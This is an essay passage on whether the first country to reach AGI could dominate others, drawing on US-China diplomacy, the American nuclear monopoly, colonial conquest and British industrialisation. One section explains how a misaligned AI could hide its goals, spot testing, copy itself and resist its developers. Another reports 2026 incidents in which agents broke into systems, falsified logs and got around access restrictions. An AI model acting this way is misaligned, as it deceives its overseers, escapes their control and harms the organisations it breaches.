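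The name comes from nuclear strategy, where "riding out" an attack meant having forces that could survive it, so leaders didn't have to respond immediately. In the 1950s, the superpowers feared surprise attacks. By the late 1960s, each could be reasonably confident that the other couldn't disarm it, and crises became less intense. Frelinger and Mueller want a similar change with AI, in which resilience and adaptability would give leaders time to think. Making nuclear forces survivable took years, so this approach suits a long, uneven transition better than an intelligence explosion lasting a few months.

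CNAS divides the period into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. A follower would probably be most tempted to attack when the leader was on the cusp, because the leader would soon have AGI to defend itself with. Once the leader had AGI, the follower might put more effort into stealing it. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together. A follower might then mistake ordinary progress for the final step and attack too early.

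### The US-China talks

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

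Such a channel could prevent a rogue AI from starting the kind of conflict that sabotage might. If an American system broke into a Chinese government network by itself, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for a deliberate American attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to send a warning. But both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other.

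The results so far are mostly statements. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and the warning channel was being set up. He also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Before travelling to China, he said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

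Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. He added that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes a more general account from China's state news agency Xinhua, which said Xi called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

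An agreement on military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit who develops AGI or how fast. Bessent described no inspections that would let either country verify what the other was building. The talks have therefore done little to change the incentives in Tan's model or RAND's. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

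### A race that no country wins

The argument so far assumes that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. In the last case, a country could build the first superintelligence and still lose power along with everyone else.

Their argument starts with how developers train AI. A common method rewards a system for behaviour its trainers want, but many goals can produce the same behaviour. A system might behave well in training because it shares its developers' aims, or because it has learned that good behaviour earns rewards. Tests may not reveal which, because advanced systems can often detect when someone is testing them. A system could pursue most goals more effectively if it had more resources and nobody could switch it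 off. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reasons to hide them, copy itself to other computers and resist its developers.

Racing makes losing control more likely, because countries can develop AGI faster if they worry less about safety. A country that fears losing may cut safety work, keep its research secret and refuse to cooperate with its rival on safety. One careless project could be enough to cause a loss of control. If five projects each had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 41 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in the paper, warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

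Researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This forecast concerns whether such AI would emerge, not whether it would defeat human attempts to control it. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk from power-seeking AI was large or that there was none. The political scientist James Fearon questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be real even if it is hard to imagine.

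Aschenbrenner uses the same danger as an argument for racing. A country with a large lead could slow down during the intelligence explosion and use some of that lead to work on safety. If it were six months ahead, it could stop for four months and still be two months ahead. But if the safety problem took a year to solve, the country would have to choose between losing its lead and deploying a system it didn't trust. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumes China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to slow down.

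Even if an AI follows orders, it matters who gives them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States. The country would still be ahead of its rivals, but most of its citizens might lose any say in how their government used that lead.

They also doubt that China is in this race yet, since it isn't obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

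### The accidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, which investigated the attack, thought the agents acted mainly to find out how the test was scored. After the Hugging Face attack, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

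OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work. OpenAI said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of a new model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

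These pauses show how a safety problem can reduce a country's lead. If the United States were four months ahead and all its laboratories stopped for two weeks while China's continued, the lead would shrink by about an eighth. The real effect was probably smaller, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused only some of their work and other American companies could continue. A safety pause threatens a national lead most when that lead depends on a single company or government project.

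The accidents are good evidence that leading developers can't always keep their agents within limits during tests, but much weaker evidence that a country would lose control of AGI. The companies discovered the break-ins and could still stop the systems involved, though they might not be able to do the same with a superintelligence. The accidents also don't show that Chinese laboratories have better control of their AI or would pause after similar failures.

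Tan predicts that limited disasters won't stop a race because the winner would still expect to take everything. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will at least slow down after an accident, even with competitors close behind. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run within weeks, and a pause is easier to accept when nobody thinks the next few months will decide who dominates the world.

A leader might also reduce the danger by sharing some of its safety research, since it would not want a rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI could be harder to share if they also made a rival's systems more capable.

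## The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. It had a powerful technology that a hostile rival wanted and could not yet make, as the first country to build AGI might for a while. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for controlling atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin.

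### A small stockpile

The first atomic bombs were far more powerful than earlier bombs. The Los Alamos report *Yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki nuclear explosions* puts the Hiroshima bomb at 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT, and the Nagasaki bomb at 21 kilotons. But the United States had very few atomic bombs for most of its monopoly. The totals in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the averages are calculated from those totals.

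| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) | Average yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 20 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 20 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 25 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 32 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 80 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 | 62 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3,165 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives different counts, listing 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 bombs for 1945 to 1949. The two series are consistent if the department counted in the middle of each year and Gartner at the end. In that case, the United States had about 190 bombs when its monopoly ended, most of them less than 18 months old.

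Even these figures overstate the early arsenal, which consisted largely of parts. In April 1947 the United States had components for perhaps seven bombs, none of them assembled. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the state of the stockpile that year. The armed forces also lacked teams to assemble the bombs. Planners thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, a number the United States passed only in 1951.

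*History of the Nuclear Stockpile* describes the American bomb of 1947, the Mark III, as too big and heavy, slow to assemble, and fitted with a weak tail. Factories were short of explosive castings and of the initiators that start the chain reaction. Tests in the spring of 1948 showed that a new kind of core got 75 percent more yield from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark IV, used that core and went into production in March 1949, five months before the first Soviet test.

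Delivering the bombs was also hard. In May 1946 only one unit, the 509th Composite Group in New Mexico, could drop atomic bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It flew specially modified B-29s, only 23 of which were still operational at the end of the year. B-29s could not reach the main Soviet targets from the United States and return, so they needed bases in countries such as Britain and Egypt. The longer-range B-36 arrived in 1948, but the Air Force did not fully deploy it until 1951.

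### What the war plans expected

The first joint war plan, from 1946, called for dropping 196 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, but the United States had only nine at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* (2012) explains that the planners had no reliable information about the stockpile because it was secret even from them. They expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers. If that many were lost before reaching their targets, about six of the nine bombs would have arrived.

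In another plan, Pincher, American planners counted 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites against 17 Western ones. Historians later found that many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but the planners worked from the higher figure and expected the Soviet army to overrun most of Western Europe. Under Halfmoon, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in 1948, Allied troops would retreat to the Rhine and then leave through French and Italian ports, while bombers in Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa would begin an atomic offensive about 15 days after the invasion. The Allies would later have to land an army and retake the continent.

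By early 1949 the plan, now called Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, including eight bombs for Moscow. A committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied what the attack would achieve if every bomb arrived. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, predicted as many as 2.7 million deaths and a 30 to 40 percent cut in Soviet industrial capacity, but not a surrender by the Soviet government. It predicted that most Soviet people would see the attack as proof of Soviet propaganda about the West and would fight harder. Soviet forces could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although they would later run short of fuel.

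That forecast fits the experience of the Second World War. The American stockpile of 1948 had an explosive yield, in tons of TNT, about equal to the tonnage of bombs the Allies had dropped on Germany, and Germany kept fighting until foreign armies occupied it. An atomic attack would have done its damage in weeks instead of years. Harmon's committee therefore wanted the United States to be ready to use the bomb early in any war, though it saw the bomb as a way to help armies win.

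### Diplomacy under the monopoly

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic facilities and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted atomic bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before any controls began.

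Each plan would have exposed one side by making it act first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own programme and let in inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Even after giving them up, the United States would have known how to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on its rival. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic commission voted on the American plan that December, and the plan went no further. The United States could make the offer because it had a monopoly, but for the same reason the Soviet Union suspected an attempt to keep the lead for good. A leader in AGI that offered to share control later would face the same suspicion.

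The Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin in June 1948, when the United States had about 50 atomic bombs. Truman sent B-29s to Britain, but they had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949. The American monopoly had not discouraged him from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes.

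The crisis also showed how little thought the government had given to using its advantage. NSC-30, a September 1948 paper, required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons if war came. Although written three years after Hiroshima, it was among the first attempts to set a formal policy on their use, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, “United States Policy on Atomic Warfare”*.

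Truman had other reasons for caution. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and voters did not want another war. During the blockade, he told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women and children. Cost was also a concern. In 1948 the government's Air Policy Commission recommended a bigger air force, but Time reported that even this force would not be large enough to win a war outright. The commissioners thought a force large enough to do that would drain the peacetime economy too much.

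### The case for striking first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose work on growth Binder borrowed, favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. General Curtis LeMay, who took over the atomic bomber force in October 1948, said the United States did not have to "take the first blow", though he denied wanting to attack the next day. His predecessor, George Kenney, argued that a first strike would not count as preventive war, "because we are already at war".

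The Truman administration rejected the idea of a preventive war. In 1950 it publicly disowned a speech in which its navy secretary advocated one, and the Air Force suspended a general who had said similar things. NSC-68, the main statement of American strategy that year, argued that an attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

The two objections are hard to separate for the years of the monopoly, because a government that can't win by attacking gives up little by choosing not to attack. Until 1948 the United States lacked the means to dominate the Soviet Union. There is better evidence of restraint from the years just after the monopoly, when the Soviet Union had a few bombs and the United States had hundreds. American forces fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and were at times close to defeat, but they never used a nuclear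 weapon.

By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. President Eisenhower's advisers gave him three options, one of which was preventive war. He dismissed it, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." By then the Soviet Union could have destroyed cities in Western Europe in return, so fear for allies may have mattered as much as conscience. No American president ever had an arsenal big enough to defeat the Soviet Union while the Soviet Union was unable to hit back.

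So the case gives only moderate support to the view that leaders hold back. It concerns one elected government, so it is weak evidence of what a dictator would have done with the same monopoly. That government also could have won only by killing millions of people and then invading. If AGI let a country disable its rival's army without many deaths, the moral objection would be weaker and the practical one might disappear.

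### Espionage and the length of the lead

American officials expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and it repeated that date in September, three weeks after the Soviet test. The war plan Bushwacker assumed that the enemy would still have no atomic weapons in a war in 1952. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington warned after the test that Soviet technical capacity was "much greater than our most pessimistic experts had previously believed".

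Spies account for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The American physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass also passed information to the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs also reported how much bomb material American plants were making, so Moscow could roughly estimate how few bombs the United States had.

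Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Spies could not supply uranium, reactors or a plutonium factory, and obtaining the uranium and building the plants took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. The United States also published an official report in August 1945 that described the main methods of making bomb material, so other countries could learn which methods worked.

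A delay of one or two years would have mattered because the American stockpile was growing fast. If the Soviet Union had tested its bomb two years later, the United States would have had 438 bombs when its monopoly ended, just above the number its planners had thought necessary. If the test had come when the CIA predicted, the United States would have had well over a thousand. The spies may therefore have ended the monopoly shortly before it became much more dangerous to the Soviet Union.

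### A jump that did not repeat itself

The atomic bomb is one of the clearest cases of sudden technological progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosives by relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to match a given weight of another explosive. Grace (2015) calculates that this measure doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, and then more than eleven times when the first ones appeared. At the earlier exponential rate, that jump would have taken about 7,000 years. Other estimates of the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

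Energy per kilogram is a poor measure of military power, though. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy flattens only about 100 times the area, because much of the energy goes upwards or into places it has already destroyed. Early atomic bombs also cost more than the TNT they replaced. On AI Impacts' rough figures, in 2014 dollars, they cost $16,800 for each ton of TNT replaced, or $111,000 including the Manhattan Project, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The essay *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the cost per death instead and finds that by 1950 atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing. So atomic bombs took several years to become cost-effective, and although their energy per kilogram was an advance equal to thousands of years of earlier progress, they did not bring the United States domination during its four-year monopoly.

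AGI might differ most from the atomic bomb after the leap. An atomic bomb could not help design the next one. Physicists did that work, and making better bombs took more tests and more factories. The bomb also did not make the American economy larger. The United States had spent more than $2 billion on atomic weapons by mid-1946, and each further bomb was another expense. An AGI that improved its successors and earned money could fund its own growth, if the premises of speed and scale hold.

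The bomb also left the need for soldiers almost unchanged. A single crew could destroy a city, but only a large army could have occupied the Soviet Union, and the United States had just sent most of its army home. Robot forces could replace those soldiers, but they would have to be built in large numbers. A leading country with AGI but few factories would therefore be in a position rather like that of the United States in 1947, which had the bomb but limited means of using it.

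A stolen AI model is also quicker to put to use than a stolen bomb design, and it goes out of date much sooner. The Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could use the stolen plans of the Nagasaki bomb, but the design was still good in 1949. Nor did the Soviet Union need to match the American arsenal to make President Kennedy very careful over Cuba in 1962. The United States had 25,540 warheads that year, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union had about an eighth as many, and only a few dozen missiles that could reach American cities from its own territory.

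Nobody knows whether a small amount of AGI would deter a country with a lot of it. If it didn't, the follower would have to keep up with the leader, which is much harder than what the Soviet Union had to do. But a follower with a working nuclear deterrent would not depend on its AI alone to deter the leader.

### Where AGI might give a weaker monopoly

AGI may be harder to recognise than an atomic bomb, a difference that does not favour the leader. The Modern War Institute at West Point, in an essay that finds the nuclear comparison only partly useful, points out that the bombing of Hiroshima was unmistakable. The Soviet test was secret, but American aircraft collected its radioactive dust on paper filters, and some senior officials still refused to believe it until they saw more evidence. AGI may have no equivalent of a test explosion, and even its builders may take time to agree that they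 have it.

Japan surrendered within days of the second atomic bomb, although historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. A government that announced it had AGI would have to convince its rivals that the system could defeat them, without showing them how, which would make it harder to coerce them. If it kept its lead quiet, rivals would have less warning, and it might use the extra time to build weapons or factories.

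The Modern War Institute also stresses that private companies are developing AI and often publish their research openly, while the Manhattan Project's scientists worked for the state in isolation. A 1946 American law cut off nearly all atomic cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and then had to make its own. A government that wanted the same control over AGI would have to take that control from firms whose income depends on selling access. Those sales would also spread the benefits, so rivals and allies might feel less need to catch up than Britain and the Soviet Union did.

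The effects of AI may also be gradual, and the essay cites Ding on how slowly broad technologies such as electricity spread. The bomb had a narrower use and needed only bombers and bases, yet the United States still took years to provide them. The monopoly is therefore a reason to doubt that AGI would change the balance of power within months. Copying a trained model takes minutes, whereas each bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium. But a shortage of chips could limit the leader in much the same way.

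The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence more completely. It argues that the first country to get AGI would have such an advantage that the nuclear stalemate would give way to a race, with both sides tempted to deploy unsafe systems. But the right comparison is with 1945, before the stalemate, because the first country to reach AGI would be in the position the United States held then. The American lead closed before the United States could use it to dominate anyone. The Lowy Institute assumes that a lead in AGI would not close in the same way, which is the point in dispute.

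AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains that writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, use a different nuclear analogy, which compares AI to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium. Little happens as people add material until the pile reaches critical mass, when the reaction suddenly outpaces the people adding it. This analogy supports the idea of a fast start to AI self-improvement, but it doesn't address whether the country that has the AI could then dominate others.

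Aschenbrenner likens AGI to the atomic bomb, a more efficient way of bombing cities, and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, a way of destroying countries. The stockpile figures support his view that the hydrogen bomb was a large advance, because the average American weapon was about 130 times as powerful in 1957 as in 1949. But the United States first tested a hydrogen device in late 1952, three years after the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, so the American monopoly ended before the weapon that might have made it decisive existed. On this comparison, a country that built AGI first would also need to reach superintelligence before its rival had either AGI or some other means of hitting back, and today's likely rivals already have nuclear weapons.

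## The comparison with colonial conquest and the Industrial Revolution

The American atomic monopoly ended without giving the United States control over its rival. Spain achieved far more with a much smaller force between 1519 and 1533, when two expeditions of a few hundred men each overthrew the rulers of the two largest empires in the Americas. Supporters of the claim about AGI often have these conquests in mind.

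### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo makes the comparison at length in an essay for AI Impacts. He warns that he is not a historian, and he writes mainly about whether an AI, rather than a country, could take over the world. He discusses the Portuguese campaign in the Indian Ocean as well as the two Spanish conquests.

| Commander | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
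| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Captured the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec one | Ruled through puppets; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506 to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Wealthy trading states, some with more cannons than he had | Took strategic ports |

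Cortés entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the city rose against the Spanish in 1520, Cortés fled with heavy losses, then returned with a much larger army of local allies. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him and gave orders through him.

Kokotajlo thinks European technology was better, but not by enough to explain these results. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had done this kind of thing before. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. If Kokotajlo is right, a country with a moderate lead could dominate others long before it had the half of world output that Davidson's growth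 argument requires.

### Disease, allies and luck

Historians give the Spaniards less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall attributes most of the outcome to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

The size of the armies supports his point about allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined the final assault on Tenochtitlan alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of the winning side. Gardiner also points out in *The Aztec Empire* that many accounts of the war come from Spaniards who wanted to justify it. They had little reason to play down their own part.

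The role of disease is harder to settle. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after the Spaniards had fled it, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that the defenders still fought hard. But smallpox also killed the new emperor a few months before the siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war that he exploited.

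Albuquerque had no help from plague or civil war, so his campaign is Kokotajlo's best answer to this objection. But it was much less ambitious, because Albuquerque seized ports without trying to conquer the empires inland. In 1513 he also failed to take Aden, which would have let him control the entrance to the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo argues that he did not choose only successes, because Spain defeated both of the largest empires in the Americas. But other expeditions with the same weapons failed, so the technology made conquest on that scale possible but not likely. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them are known to have survived.

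A country that led in AGI would face states with working governments, and nothing like smallpox would have weakened them first. But it might find allies. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they hated the Aztecs, and Spain later broke its promises to its allies and ruled them too. Countries today might likewise accept the leader's AI because they fear a neighbour more than they fear the leader.

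Cortés sailed without permission, and the governor of Cuba sent an army to arrest him. The Spanish Crown got its empire from men it could barely control, and in the 1540s it had to put down a rebellion by Pizarro's brother. A government that hopes to dominate the world through an AI might have similar trouble controlling the AI.

### The First Opium War

Britain's war with China from 1839 to 1842 is a better test of what industrial technology can do against a large, organised state. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy was about six times the size of Britain's in 1820. When Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants, Britain sent warships and troops. At its largest, the force had fewer than 20,000 soldiers and sailors, many of them Indian. China had several hundred thousand soldiers but had to spread them along a coast where the British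 could land almost anywhere.

The *Nemesis*, an iron steamship of the East India Company, could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the wind. In July 1842 the British sailed up the Yangtze and took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing. The next month China agreed to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay 21 million silver dollars. Fewer than 100 British soldiers died in battle, though disease killed many more.

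Britain's defeat of China is strong evidence that a country with a technical lead can defeat one with a much larger economy. Steamers helped Britain reach the place where it could do the most damage, so it did not have to beat the whole Chinese army. An AI that found such a weak point in a rival's power grid or command network might have a similar effect. But most of the British fleet still used sails, and British troops had better guns and training, so steam was only part of the reason Britain won.

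Britain also wanted trade and made no attempt to govern China. It fought a second war from 1856 to get further concessions. China had changed its armed forces little since the first war, although it had seen what steamships could do. Japan reacted differently after American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854. It reorganised its government, bought foreign ships and hired foreign instructors, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Japan had half a century to catch up, but countries that fell behind in an intelligence explosion would not have that long.

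Neither the Aztecs nor the Chinese could strike back at their attackers' homelands. A country behind in AGI could still do so if it had nuclear missiles on submarines, and no colonial war tested how much a technical lead helps against a rival with that ability.

### Holding what a lead had won

Ruling a conquered country took many more people than defeating its army. Spain took 40 years to gain full control of Peru, and during one rebellion the Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Portugal had little more than a million people and could not defend its distant ports indefinitely. It lost Hormuz in 1622 and Malacca in 1641. A letter from Lisbon to India took about six months, so a commander who asked for instructions waited at least a year.

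Britain governed nearly 300 million people in India around 1900 with a senior civil service of about 1,000. It could do so only because Indians served as clerks, police and soldiers. In 1857 most of the Bengal army rebelled, and Britain had to bring in troops from elsewhere to regain control.

Settlers could hold land more firmly, but not always for the country that sent them. Britain's American colonists had British technology but their own interests, and they won independence in 1783. Most of Spain's mainland colonies had also won independence by 1825.

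AGI would remove some of these limits. A leader could copy AI administrators as easily as AI engineers, send them orders in seconds and perhaps replace local soldiers with robots. It could also try to keep the ability to switch off systems it had placed abroad, a power no colonial government had over its settlers. The leader would still need enough robots to occupy a country, and its AI would have to stay obedient.

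Davidson expects German factories to build many of the first advanced robots. A commenter on the Forethought essay replied that Europeans had built factories, mines and railways across Africa, the Americas and India without giving those places equal power. It mattered more who owned and understood the machines than where they were. The commenter noted that the colonies eventually became independent, but expected nothing similar after an industrial explosion. Germany is also a poor match for a colony because it already has its own engineers, army and government.

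### Britain's share of world output

Industrialisation may be a better guide than conquest to how far AGI could put one economy ahead of the rest. The table gives Maddison's estimates for the United Kingdom, which are rounded and include all of Ireland until its partition. The figures for 1500 and 1700 are very uncertain.

| Year | Share of world population | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
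| 1500 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1700 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| 1820 | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 1870 | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| 1913 | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| 1950 | 2.0% | 6.5% |

Britain, the first industrial country, never came close to producing half of the world's output. Even with India's output included, its share in 1870 was only about 21 percent.

Britain's lead looks larger in manufacturing alone, which is the better measure of industrial power. The historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing rose tenfold, from about 2 percent in 1750 to 20 percent in 1860, then fell to 14 percent by 1913. This share, too, stayed well below half.

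In his Forethought essay, Davidson gives a figure of about 70 percent for America's share after AGI. The figure relies on an eightfold rise in Britain's share, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, according to a footnote.

Davidson multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, because multiplying America's 25 percent share would give an impossible 200 percent. The ratio is now 1 to 3, so eight times as much American output would make it 8 to 3, giving America about 73 percent of the total. The same method gives China, which starts at about 20 percent, two-thirds.

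This step is sound. Britain's ratio to the rest of the world rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of 8.6, so eight is slightly cautious. The starting year is the weak point. Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from about 1760, and Britain's share had already more than doubled by 1700. The factor is very different for later starting years in Maddison's figures.

| Period | Britain's share of world output | Rise in its ratio to the rest of the world | American share after the same rise |
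|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1900, on Davidson's figures | 1% to 8% | 8.6-fold | 74% |
| 1700 to 1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3-fold | 52% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8-fold | 38% |

The United States would end up barely above the 50 percent that Davidson's argument requires if the comparison starts in 1700, and well below it if the comparison starts in 1820. China would reach about 45 percent with the 3.3-fold rise.

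A country with 1 percent of world output can grow by selling to the other 99 percent and buying their raw materials, while a country with a quarter of world output has fewer customers and suppliers relative to its size. On the other hand, about half of Britain's relative gain between 1700 and 1870 came from its faster-growing population, and AGI could add workers far faster than population growth did. British income per person rose by less than 1 percent a year for much of the Industrial Revolution. AGI might therefore have a larger effect than industrialisation, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from Britain's record.

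### A second Great Divergence?

The White House Council of Economic Advisers draws the same parallel in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). Historians use the name Great Divergence for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and the Council asks whether AI will cause another. It calls AI "a profound economic inflection point", as quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026). But the Council largely sets AGI aside and concentrates on today's narrower AI.

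The studies the Council collects estimate that AI would raise the level of GDP by about 1 percent to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. These studies assume that AI replaces people only partly. For full replacement, the Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which the economy grows 45 percent a year.

The Council also reports that AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. American railway investment, by comparison, peaked at 2.6 percent of GDP in 1854. The economists think the AI figure seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, but it doesn't, because building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI inside them never makes anyone more productive. According to a footnote, the 1.3 percent doesn't include any productivity gains.

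On the Council's figures, the American lead depends a lot on what one counts:

- Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The Council puts China's public spending at $56 billion in 2025. Adding that to China's private total would cut the American advantage from about 12 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, though the years don't match and the sum leaves out American public money.
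- The American share of the world's AI computing power, about three-quarters, comes from data that cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total.
- The United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems by 2024. Yet the best model from Israel, last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the American frontier.
- Americans account for 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent.

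One comparison in the paper is weak. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 since late 2022, and the economists credit their "forward-looking view" of technology. But the partnership dates only from 2025, so it can't explain the earlier growth.

The widest gap in these figures is between countries that can afford to use AI and countries that lack reliable electricity. A divergence along these lines would resemble the first Great Divergence, in which Britain, the United States, Germany and later Japan all pulled away from poorer countries. It would leave many countries behind, but not the leader's main rivals.

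### How Britain's lead eroded

Britain tried for decades to keep its industrial methods at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of many machines until 1843, but neither policy worked for long. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery largely from memory. His machines were running by the end of 1790, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented the original. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, took textile machinery to what is now Belgium around 1800. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell studied power looms on a visit to Britain and had his own version built in Massachusetts by 1814.

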